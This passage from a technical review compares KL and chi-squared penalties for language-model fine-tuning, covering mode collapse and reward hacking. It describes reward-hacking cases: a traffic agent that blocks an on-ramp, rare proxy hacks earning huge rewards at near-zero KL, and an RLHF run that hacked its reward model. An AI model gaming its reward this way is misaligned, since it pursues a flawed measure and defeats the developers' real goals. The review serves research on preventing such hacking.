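| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead over the baselines could be noise. The forward KL version did better, leading RLOO by 0.74, so the direction of KL may have mattered here even with MARA in use. The table has no row for plain forward KL, though the GRPO row may be close to one if that run used the usual k3 loss.

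The third test, on designing drug molecules, added MARA to REINVENT, an established method that also keeps its model close to a pretrained one. It allowed 10,000 evaluations of the reward and did not compare directions of KL. On one task, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 over five seeds, but a count of structurally separate groups fell from 67 to 59. On a harder task, the number scoring above 0.85 rose from 1,098 to 1,235. MARA's advantage on the first task shrank to between 0.7% and 2% at two larger values of REINVENT's reward-scaling parameter.

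Other methods also change the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward term, which a KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome. Without a penalty, the resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but reshapes the reference distribution at points where the model is uncertain.

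### When the model cannot reach its optimum

In their main argument, GX-Chen and colleagues assume that the policy can match its target. According to the abstract of the final version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the penalty determines both the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. This is more compatible with the textbook rule, because the choice of divergence matters when the policy can't match the target exactly.

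*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) develops this objection for rewards of 0 and 1. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under reverse KL approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. To match it, a language model would need accurate estimates, at every token, of how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Real models' estimates are only rough, so training can reach only imperfect policies, and the one that scores best on the objective may be concentrated.

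Dymetman illustrates this with three correct answers and two wrong ones.

| Distribution | Three correct answers | Two wrong answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10%, 22%, 18% | 25%, 25% | 50% |
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Varied policy | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5% | 2.8%, 4.2% | 93% |
| Concentrated policy | 5%, 5%, 88% | 1%, 1% | 98% |

Suppose the model can represent only the last two policies. The concentrated policy is less varied, but its success rate is five points higher, and at a small enough β this advantage outweighs its larger penalty. With reverse KL, this happens below β ≈ 0.064.

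A forward KL penalty changes this very little. With the same numbers, the concentrated policy scores higher when β is below about 0.048. If training instead drops the reward term and minimises forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, the varied policy does better, with a divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.91 for the concentrated one. Dymetman's objection therefore supports much of the textbook rule for methods that fit a chosen target, but it gives little support to forward KL as a penalty.

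Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested such a method on theorem proving. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs can be checked automatically. They used 10,000 problems and kept 200 of them for testing. In every run with their method, the target was the filtered model, but they varied the α-divergence used to measure the distance to it. Their α convention is the opposite of Wang and colleagues', with values near 0 meaning forward KL and values near 1 meaning reverse KL.

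For a correct proof, the training weight is (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, where p is the proof's probability under the filtered model and π is its probability under the policy. At α = 0, a correct proof that the policy now rarely generates gets a very large weight, which the program caps. When α is close to 1, all correct proofs get nearly the same weight and training becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

Low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods in the study, including GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), and values near 1 gave the highest pass@1. This is good evidence that the direction of KL matters when a model is fitting a fixed target, since the target was the same throughout. The gains in pass@256 are small in absolute terms, since two percentage points is four test problems. Pass@256 also doesn't measure how many different proofs the model finds. The method has no separate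 reward term or added penalty, so the result can't be applied to a forward KL penalty in GRPO.

### How large a reward gap each penalty withstands

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a more general limit on penalties. They group responses into strategies that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and treat each strategy as one option with a fixed reward. For any probability p below 100%, the optimal policy under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty puts at least p on the best strategy once the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold.

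The penalties' thresholds differ greatly, so the theorem does not imply that the penalties are equally weak. The table shows the reward gap, in multiples of β, at which the best strategy reaches each share. The values come from the optimal-policy formulas, assuming that the best strategy has a reference probability of 10% and all the other strategies have the same lower reward.

| Penalty | Gap for a 99% share | Gap for a 99.9% share |
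|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 4.4β | 6.7β |
| Reverse KL | 6.8β | 9.1β |
| Half chi-squared | 9.9β | 10.0β |
| Forward KL | 89.9β | 899.9β |

Forward KL can keep outputs varied at a much larger reward gap between strategies than reverse KL can, but common values of β are so small that the gap can still be too large. For example, a gap of 0.1 is 100β when β = 0.001. Forward KL also preserves the probability of bad strategies, not just good ones.

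How far the theorem applies depends on whether a language model can separate good attempts from bad ones within a strategy. Suppose the reference model uses methods A and B equally often, and they succeed 60% and 50% of the time. At β = 0.01, reverse KL over whole responses removes the failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions, so A's share rises only to about 55%. If the model can't tell in advance which attempts will fail, it can change only how often it uses each method. Using the success rates as the two methods' rewards then raises A's share to more than 99.99%. The strategy-level model therefore assumes a limitation like the one Dymetman describes.

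Huang, Xu and Li also trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO and with versions that added a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. All of them eventually collapsed. For the KL version, they cite the original GRPO work, whose k3 loss has a forward KL gradient. If they used that loss, their run is evidence against relying on forward KL computed from the policy's own samples.

### Stronger penalties, and penalties on correct answers only

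A larger β helps outputs stay varied despite a given reward gap, but it also limits how much the model can learn. Both effects appeared in the penalty tests in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, where the strongest coefficient, β = 0.3, went with a high pass@8 on the planning task and a very low one on the algebra task. The study measures diversity as the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt are different solutions, as judged by a task-specific program. On the planning task, this measure stayed at 0.931, roughly the value for 14 or 15 equally common solutions.

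The difference is less surprising given the starting success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the reverse KL optimum at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 28. A model that starts at 50% can reach 97%, while one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 2.7%. The forward KL optimum would reach 70% even from 0.1%, although the model would first have to produce enough correct answers during training.

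These tests varied the penalty's strength but not its direction, so they don't show whether forward or reverse KL works better. Readers reusing the coefficient should check the training code, because a k3 loss would make the penalty forward KL.

A more selective approach leaves the model free to abandon its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a penalty called CoKL, for correctness-conditioned KL. Let Z be the policy's total probability of a correct answer and Z_ref the reference model's, and let π⁺ and π⁻ be the policy's distributions among correct and incorrect answers. Forward KL then splits exactly into three parts:

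KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(Z_ref‖Z) + Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻)

The term KL(Z_ref‖Z) compares the two success rates and penalizes any improvement in accuracy. The last term preserves the mix of wrong answers, which has no obvious value. CoKL keeps only KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), so the policy can move all its probability from wrong answers to correct ones without increasing the penalty. CoKL's optimum is the filtered model for every β above zero.

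Full KL in either direction leaves some probability on wrong answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a starting success rate of 10%, that probability was negligible under reverse KL and about 9% under forward KL. CoKL's advantage at the optimum is therefore mainly over forward KL, unless β is large or the starting model rarely succeeds.

To compute CoKL, the program generates answers from the reference model before training and stores the correct ones. During training, it raises the probability of these stored answers and lowers that of the correct answers the policy currently gives. These effects cancel on average when the two sets have the same mix of solutions, but if the policy overuses one solution, they shift probability towards the others. If a batch contains no correct answers from the policy, CoKL only raises the probability of the stored answers, which helps the model recover.

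CoKL balanced learning a new task with keeping old skills better than existing penalties did, both in a simulation with several correct solutions and in continued training of language models of several sizes. Part of this advantage may come from the stored answers, since an ordinary full KL penalty does not use a checker's verdict on the reference model's responses. Plain replay of the same answers is a stricter baseline. Its loss, KL(π_ref⁺‖π), equals the CoKL penalty minus log Z, so replay preserves the same mix of correct answers and also trains the policy to be correct more often.

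### Why training loses variety that the optimum would keep

In a simple model where each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, gradient ascent on reward changes response y's score by π(y)(R(y) − R̄). If two correct answers have the same reward but probabilities of 9% and 1%, the score of the more common one rises nine times as fast, and the ratio between their probabilities grows. The optimal policy would keep that ratio at nine to one, but ordinary gradient steps do not preserve it.

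*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* describes the same feedback loop for whole groups of solutions. A solution with a small early lead appears in more samples and receives more reinforcement, even though binary rewards on their own do not favour concentration. As a solution becomes rare, it stops appearing in the samples and its expected contribution to the gradient shrinks towards zero. In tests with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three training objectives.

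Random sampling further reduces variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal update with binary rewards preserves the relative proportions of correct answers. To study the effect of sampling noise over many updates, they consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, each given the same reward. To first order, the model's probabilities do not change on average, but its expected entropy still falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function.

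Suppose, as an idealised case, that a model starts by giving two answers equally often and, in each round, replaces its probabilities with the frequencies in eight samples. The expected chance that two responses differ falls by one eighth per round, from 50% at the start to about 3.5% after 20 rounds. Nothing favours either answer, but once one is missing from a batch it can never return. Real updates are much smaller, so the drift is slower. Huang, Yan and colleagues also tested a reward of −1 for every sample, and the expected decline in entropy remained, even though such a reward might seem likely to increase variety.

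Their remedy, conditional KL, also acts on the distribution among correct answers. They report that it preserves different kinds of solution while restricting reward less than ordinary KL does. Like CoKL, it is designed to slow the loss of existing variety, whereas MARA is designed to spread probability more evenly among good answers than the reference model did.

Where the penalty's samples come from matters once an answer is already rare. In the earlier case, the reference model gives an unusual correct solution 1% of the time, and the policy now gives it once in a million. Suppose the policy almost always gives the standard solution, whose reference probability is 9%. In the softmax model, the reverse KL penalty raises the unusual solution's score by about 0.000012β per step, and half chi-squared has almost the same effect. Forward KL raises it by about 0.01β, more than 800 times as much,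 because its effect on the score is β(π_ref − π), which does not fade as the policy's probability approaches zero.

This stronger pull occurs in practice only if the solution appears in the samples, which is much more likely with stored reference answers than with the policy's own responses. This difference explains how GX-Chen and colleagues' theory is consistent with the successes of forward KL in DPH-RL. It also explains how standard GRPO can lose variety even though its usual penalty already has a forward KL gradient.

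Stored answers protect only the solutions they contain. Eight reference responses to a prompt have a 7.7% chance of including a solution that the model gives 1% of the time, and 100 responses have a 63% chance. The replay method in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* also collects solutions that appear during training. It keeps one example of each and replays them all equally, however often each was found. Adding this replay to a version of GRPO raised both accuracy and diversity on all five kinds of task and at all three model sizes. The method requires a program that can recognise when two correct answers are different, which is easy for a graph colouring and much harder for an essay.

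## Choosing a penalty to limit reward hacking

A penalty stops a reward hack only if the hack increases the penalty by more than it increases the proxy reward. Reverse KL is weakest against hacks that are rare and score extremely well, because a response can become a million times more probable and still add almost nothing to the penalty if it stays rare. Chi-squared penalizes such responses far more heavily, and most of the theory supports using it. The evidence from language models is more limited, and the main comparison probably did not test the two penalties named in it.

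### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of scoring above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least c to the average reward. If the reference model produces them with probability q, the reverse KL is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/q). Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain in reward stays at about c or more. With an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), the KL would level off at about c instead.

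Suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, which makes its average reward 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives these values:

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | Policy's probability above t | Average proxy reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Half chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 50,000 |
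| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 50 million |

If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy still behaves like the reference model at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the optimal policy under reverse KL also fails, because its normaliser Z, the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's responses, is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β.

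Light tails give a much better result, but only under strong assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. A reward model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on those answers, and optimisation can find them. In the earlier three-response example, the reward never exceeded 10, but the hack still received 93% of the probability under reverse KL at β = 1.

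To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in reward.

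These tests found no low-KL hack of the kind in the construction, though 16,000 samples are too few to rule out responses that occur once in a million. A developer can exclude the heavy-tailed case by using a bounded reward, either from a checker that returns 0 or 1 or by clipping a reward model's scores.

### What a limit on chi-squared guarantees

Chi-squared limits the proxy gain because of a short identity. For any quantity X that depends on the response, the difference between its averages under the policy and the reference model is E_ref[(u − 1)X]. Subtracting X's reference average changes nothing, since u − 1 averages zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

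E_π[X] − E_ref[X] ≤ σ_X · √χ²

where σ_X is the standard deviation of X under the reference model and χ² is the full chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half. If X is the proxy reward, a policy can gain a great deal only if its chi-squared divergence is large. This holds even for heavy-tailed rewards, provided that their variance is finite.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a limit on the possible gain that grows more slowly when the divergence is large. They use Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), so capping it also caps chi-squared. For reward tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1, the gain grows at most like the divergence to the power 1/θ. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they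 trained models on rewards with artificially heavy tails and on rewards vulnerable to adversarial tokens. Training with higher-order Rényi penalties inflated extreme rewards less than training with KL did, and kept proxy and true reward closer together.

A limit on proxy gain does not show that the true reward rises. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address this by assuming that the two rewards have a positive correlation r over the reference model's behaviour. Their bound follows from applying the same inequality to the disagreement between the rewards:

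1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. Call the proxy P and the true reward T.
2. Define the disagreement as P − rT. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r².
3. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the policy's average disagreement is at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

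Both gains are in standard deviations. This agrees with the theorem as Laidlaw and colleagues state it. As before, χ² is the full divergence, so a value from the halved version needs to be doubled first.

For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the policy has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required χ² = 4, the lower bound would be (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

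The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the guarantee's limit is positive only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 60% at r = 0.8 and 87% at r = 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the limit positive.

On a single prompt, if the optimal policy under half chi-squared has not reduced any response's probability to zero, u − 1 equals the response's proxy reward minus the average, divided by β. The gain in true reward is then the covariance of the two rewards divided by β, which is positive whenever they are positively correlated. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation gives a true gain of 0.8 standard deviations, not just 0.5. In the three-response example at β = 1, this explains why true reward rises from 0.400 to 0.636 despite the hack. Reverse KL has the same property only approximately,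 when β is large enough that the exponential is nearly linear.

A developer can measure the correlation by sampling responses from the reference model, collecting careful human ratings, and comparing them with the proxy's scores. A high correlation on those samples justifies a limit on chi-squared but not on KL, because KL can be very small even when chi-squared is very large, as in the table above.

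### Experiments in traffic, medicine and chat

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on four realistic tasks, three of them simulations from outside language modelling.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling some of the cars that merge onto a highway | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute |
| Setting lockdown levels in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Includes that cost |
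| Giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Emphasises the price of insulin | Measures the patient's health risk |
| Training a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model (RLHF) | A reward model fine-tuned from a 70-million-parameter model | A reward model with 8 billion parameters |

In every task, the rewards were correlated under the reference policy, and training without a penalty broke the correlation. In the traffic task, the trained car stopped on the on-ramp and blocked everyone behind it. Cars already on the highway kept moving fast, so the average speed was high, but the blocked drivers' commutes grew indefinitely.

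The experiments varied the divergence (KL or chi-squared) and what the penalty compares. An action penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. An occupancy penalty compares how often they reach each situation and take each action there, so it also penalizes small changes that lead to unusual situations later. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

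| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
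| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Most of the improvement in the insulin task came from penalising visited states. Adding states to the penalty raised the score by about 27 thousand with chi-squared and 25 thousand with KL, whereas switching between the divergences changed the score by less than 1.5 thousand. Slightly smaller doses at each step incur only a small action penalty, but they eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

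When the penalty was computed over both states and actions, chi-squared beat KL in all three simulations, though by modest amounts. When it was computed over actions alone, KL was slightly ahead in two of the three. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties on states alone, where KL had the better median in the traffic and pandemic simulations, although its traffic results varied enormously between seeds. The clearest win for chi-squared was in a fifth task, a small grid world with a robot that waters tomatoes, where chi-squared scored 9.17 and KL's best score at any coefficient was 7.62.

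The advantage of penalising states does not carry over to ordinary RLHF, where the model writes one response to a prompt from a fixed set. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of penalty coincide in this setting. They expect a difference for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because those agents' actions affect what they see next. The RLHF column is therefore the relevant evidence for most language-model training, and its two medians differ by only 0.13.

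### What the RLHF runs compared

Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained chat models with the reference model. Over five seeds, the median win rate with the chi-squared penalty was 52.83%, ranging from 51.98% to 53.98%. With the KL penalty it was 51.50%, ranging from 11.93% to 53.75%. The 11.93% came from a run that had hacked the reward.

Five seeds are too few to show that chi-squared prevents such failures. If both penalties failed equally often and one of the ten runs failed, that run would be a KL run half the time. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Five failures in 25 KL runs and none in 25 chi-squared runs would be much more convincing. Apart from the failed run, the two ranges overlap, so there is little evidence of a difference in typical quality.

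The failed run also casts doubt on the measure of true reward. The KL runs' scores from the 8-billion-parameter reward model had a standard deviation of only 0.27. If the win rates come from the same five runs, the hacked model cannot have scored more than one point below the median, whereas models trained without a penalty scored more than seven points below it. The larger reward model apparently failed to detect most of the damage that GPT-4o-mini detected.

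Chi-squared's wider range of workable coefficients is better evidence in its favor. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the same nine coefficients for both penalties, from 0.00008 to 0.8. Chi-squared improved on the reference model's true reward at five of them, from 0.0008 to 0.08. KL improved on it at only two, 0.025 and 0.08, and at lower coefficients its median score fell to between 8.8 and 14.2. A wider range is useful because a developer normally can't see the true reward and may choose a poor coefficient.

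However, the penalties in these runs may not match their names. The paper's appendix gives the terms that Laidlaw and colleagues added to the training loss:

- chi-squared: u + 1/u − 2
- KL: log u + 1/u − 1

Each term has the right average value, but the KL term is k3 used in the loss, so its gradient on fresh samples is that of forward KL, as in GRPO. The gradient of the chi-squared term weights ∇log π by u − 1/u, which matches the gradient of half chi-squared plus forward KL. If the code follows these formulas, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and half chi-squared. In that case, it supports adding chi-squared to forward KL but includes no run with the standard reverse KL penalty.

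### Chi-squared in preference training

In preference training, reward hacking comes from gaps in the data, because a method such as DPO may give high implied rewards to some responses that never appear in the preference pairs. Huang and colleagues' χPO changes one line of DPO to reduce this risk. It uses the f-DPO loss with the mixed penalty described earlier, which replaces f′(u) with u + log u, and it clips the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected responses. The reverse KL part of the penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs and pure chi-squared does not ensure. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any weight on the reverse KL part above 0 and up to 1.

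The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy, called the comparator. With n preference pairs, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the comparator's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the comparator's full chi-squared divergence from the reference model. If the comparator always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response with probability p, then C = 1/p. The same bound therefore requires about 500 times as many pairs for a response that the reference model gives 0.1% of the time as for one that it gives half the time.

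The proof uses the inequality from the correlated-proxy bound. On the reference model's responses, the implied reward has a mean squared error ε² that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the amount of data. On another policy's responses, the error is at most about √((1 + χ²)ε²). A penalty of β times chi-squared grows faster than this error, so it cancels all but about ε²/β of it. The penalty also reduces the reward achieved by about βC, and the best β balances this loss against the remaining error. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, because a small KL does not imply a small error.

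Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). The fourth response is common and has a reward of 0. A dataset of n preference pairs often contains neither rare response, so the learner may guess wrongly which one is good. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy for that guess gives the bad rare response 96% of the time under reverse KL and about 0.5% of the time under the mixed penalty. Tuning β narrows the gap, but at its best β, reverse KL still loses about 0.030 in true reward compared with always giving the safe response, while the mixed penalty loses about 0.003.

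The theorem covers only errors that come from limited data. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, then long answers are truly better by the theorem's definition, and a chi-squared penalty of any strength will not correct that bias. The theorem also assumes that preferences come from a single underlying score for each response. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences in general, which may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

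The experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
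| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO performed practically equally at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO did much better when training ran too long or β was too small. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO's mixed penalty is stronger and its policy stayed much closer to the reference model, even in reverse KL. The experiment did not include DPO with a larger β, which might also have performed well after four epochs. It therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model when both methods have good ones. Lower sensitivity is still useful to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

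These training experiments used models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated either on a much larger model. Chi-squared also has newer competitors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared training with no regularisation, a KL penalty, a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model, and a penalty on large gradients alone. With each method's strength tuned, the gradient penalty did best in most cases, especially when the reward model was weak, so future tests of chi-squared should compare against it.

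### Choosing among sampled responses

A chi-squared penalty can also limit hacking without any training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing N uses more computation but also optimises the proxy harder, which eventually favours hacks. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* separates these two effects by approximately sampling from the optimal policy under a half chi-squared penalty, with β controlling the strength of optimisation. Additional samples then only make the approximation more accurate, and the paper's theory shows that performance does not decline as N grows.

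*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested this approach on Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers, and four reward models supplied the proxy scores. As N rose from 1 to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-N and under a softer version based on reverse KL first improved and then declined, even though the proxy reward kept rising. Chi-squared selection avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The pattern was similar for a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model when a separate reward model judged the responses.

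One method chooses a divergence between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. It uses the highest-scoring samples to estimate how many responses score near the maximum reward. If many do, it moves towards chi-squared, and if very few do, it moves towards KL. The method reached higher accuracy than chi-squared selection, and its accuracy did not later decline, but the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

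The early plateau may be partly due to the formula in *Best-of-Tails*, which makes the chi-squared weight of a response with reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, proportional to 1 + r/β. The formula omits the constant that the exact solution subtracts from the reward, so it gives the half chi-squared optimum for a larger coefficient, β plus the reference model's average reward. If that average is 0.5, no response can become more than twice as probable as it was under the reference model, however small β is. If the experiments used this formula, it kept the selection rule much closer to the reference model than chi-squared requires, and with the correct constant, results might not have stopped improving so early.

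### When the best responses are rare

The objection that chi-squared is too cautious still holds with the correct formula. Hsu and colleagues argue that KL is better for prompts with very few high-scoring responses, because the linear weights of chi-squared cannot raise the probability of those responses enough. In the earlier RLVR example with β = 0.1, half chi-squared raised a success rate of 0.1% only to 1.1%, while reverse KL raised it to 95.7%.

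Using a chi-squared penalty amounts to assuming that the reward is unreliable for responses that are rare under the reference model. This is reasonable for a reward model or preference dataset built from the reference model's responses, since neither contains much evidence about rare ones. It is much less reasonable when a reliable program checks each answer, because the program can verify a rare proof as accurately as a common one. Chi-squared is therefore a better candidate for RLHF than for RLVR on hard problems, unless the checker is easy to exploit.

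Periodically replacing the reference model with the newly trained model relaxes the limit. In the example, a first round of training to the optimum raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, a second raises it to about 12%, and a third to 100%. A rare hack with the same reward would grow just as quickly, so replacing the reference model only helps if someone checks for hacks between rounds.

### Whether forward KL limits hacking

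In theory, forward KL is the weakest of the three penalties against rare hacks. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that, with probability ε, it gives a hack instead. Then no response's ratio u falls below 1 − ε, so forward KL is at most −log(1 − ε), however rare the hack was originally. This bound is about 0.01 for a policy that hacks 1% of the time and 0.69 for one that hacks half the time. If the reward has no upper limit, even a tiny ε can produce an arbitrarily large gain with almost no forward KL, even when the reward's tail is light. Reverse KL rules this out for light tails.

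For preference training, several groups have proposed DPO+SFT, which combines DPO with an ordinary supervised loss on the reference model's responses. This loss equals forward KL plus a constant. Earlier proofs that DPO+SFT prevents over-optimisation require a convexity condition that language models do not meet. Huang and colleagues prove that, without this condition, DPO+SFT can fail on a problem where χPO succeeds.

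The RLHF runs of Laidlaw and colleagues are the closest to a direct test of forward KL against reward hacking, if their KL term had the gradient of forward KL. At the two best coefficients, the median run improved on the reference model, so a strong enough forward KL penalty limited hacking. But one of the five runs at the better of these coefficients still hacked the reward, and smaller coefficients gave little protection. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, MARA with forward KL scored higher on a separate reward model than MARA with reverse KL. Forward KL evidently doesn't always lead to hacking, though that experiment was about variety and wasn't designed to provoke hacking.

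Stored reference responses help forward KL preserve variety, but they almost never include a rare hack. The loss rises noticeably only when the hack has taken enough probability away from the stored responses. A team that uses forward KL or replay to protect variety therefore needs a separate safeguard against hacking, such as a chi-squared term computed on the policy's own samples.

### Why plots against KL favour KL

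Optimal policies under the reverse KL penalty have the highest proxy reward achievable at their level of reverse KL, because they maximize proxy reward minus a multiple of reverse KL. They also have an advantage in true reward wherever the proxy and true rewards agree, as the two usually do early in training.

The choice of axis can decide the result even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the average reward of each optimal policy, with β adjusted so that all the policies are the same distance from the reference model.

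| Distance held equal | Trained with reverse KL | Trained with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL of 0.215 | 1.057 | 1.040 |
| Full chi-squared of 0.526 | 1.057 | 1.081 |

Each penalty does best when distance is measured by that same penalty, and neither result shows which policy is more useful. With only two reward levels, as in RLVR, the success rate determines every ratio, so all the optimal policies lie on the same curve and the plot for a single prompt cannot distinguish the penalties.

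The advantage can reverse when the additional proxy reward comes from hacks. In the three-response example, the half chi-squared penalty at β = 0.3 and the reverse KL penalty at β = 1.71 both produce policies with a reverse KL of about 0.97. The KL-trained policy has a proxy reward of 2.5 and a true reward of 0.43, while the chi-squared policy has a proxy reward of 1.3 and a true reward of 0.97. A chi-squared policy that looks inefficient on a plot of proxy reward may therefore be the better model.

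A plot of true reward against proxy reward, like those in *Best-of-Tails*, avoids giving either divergence this advantage and shows where additional proxy reward stops increasing true reward. For training runs, a fair comparison includes each penalty's highest true reward over a wide range of coefficients, the width of the range that works, and the number of seeds that end in reward hacking.

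## Effects on training stability and final performance

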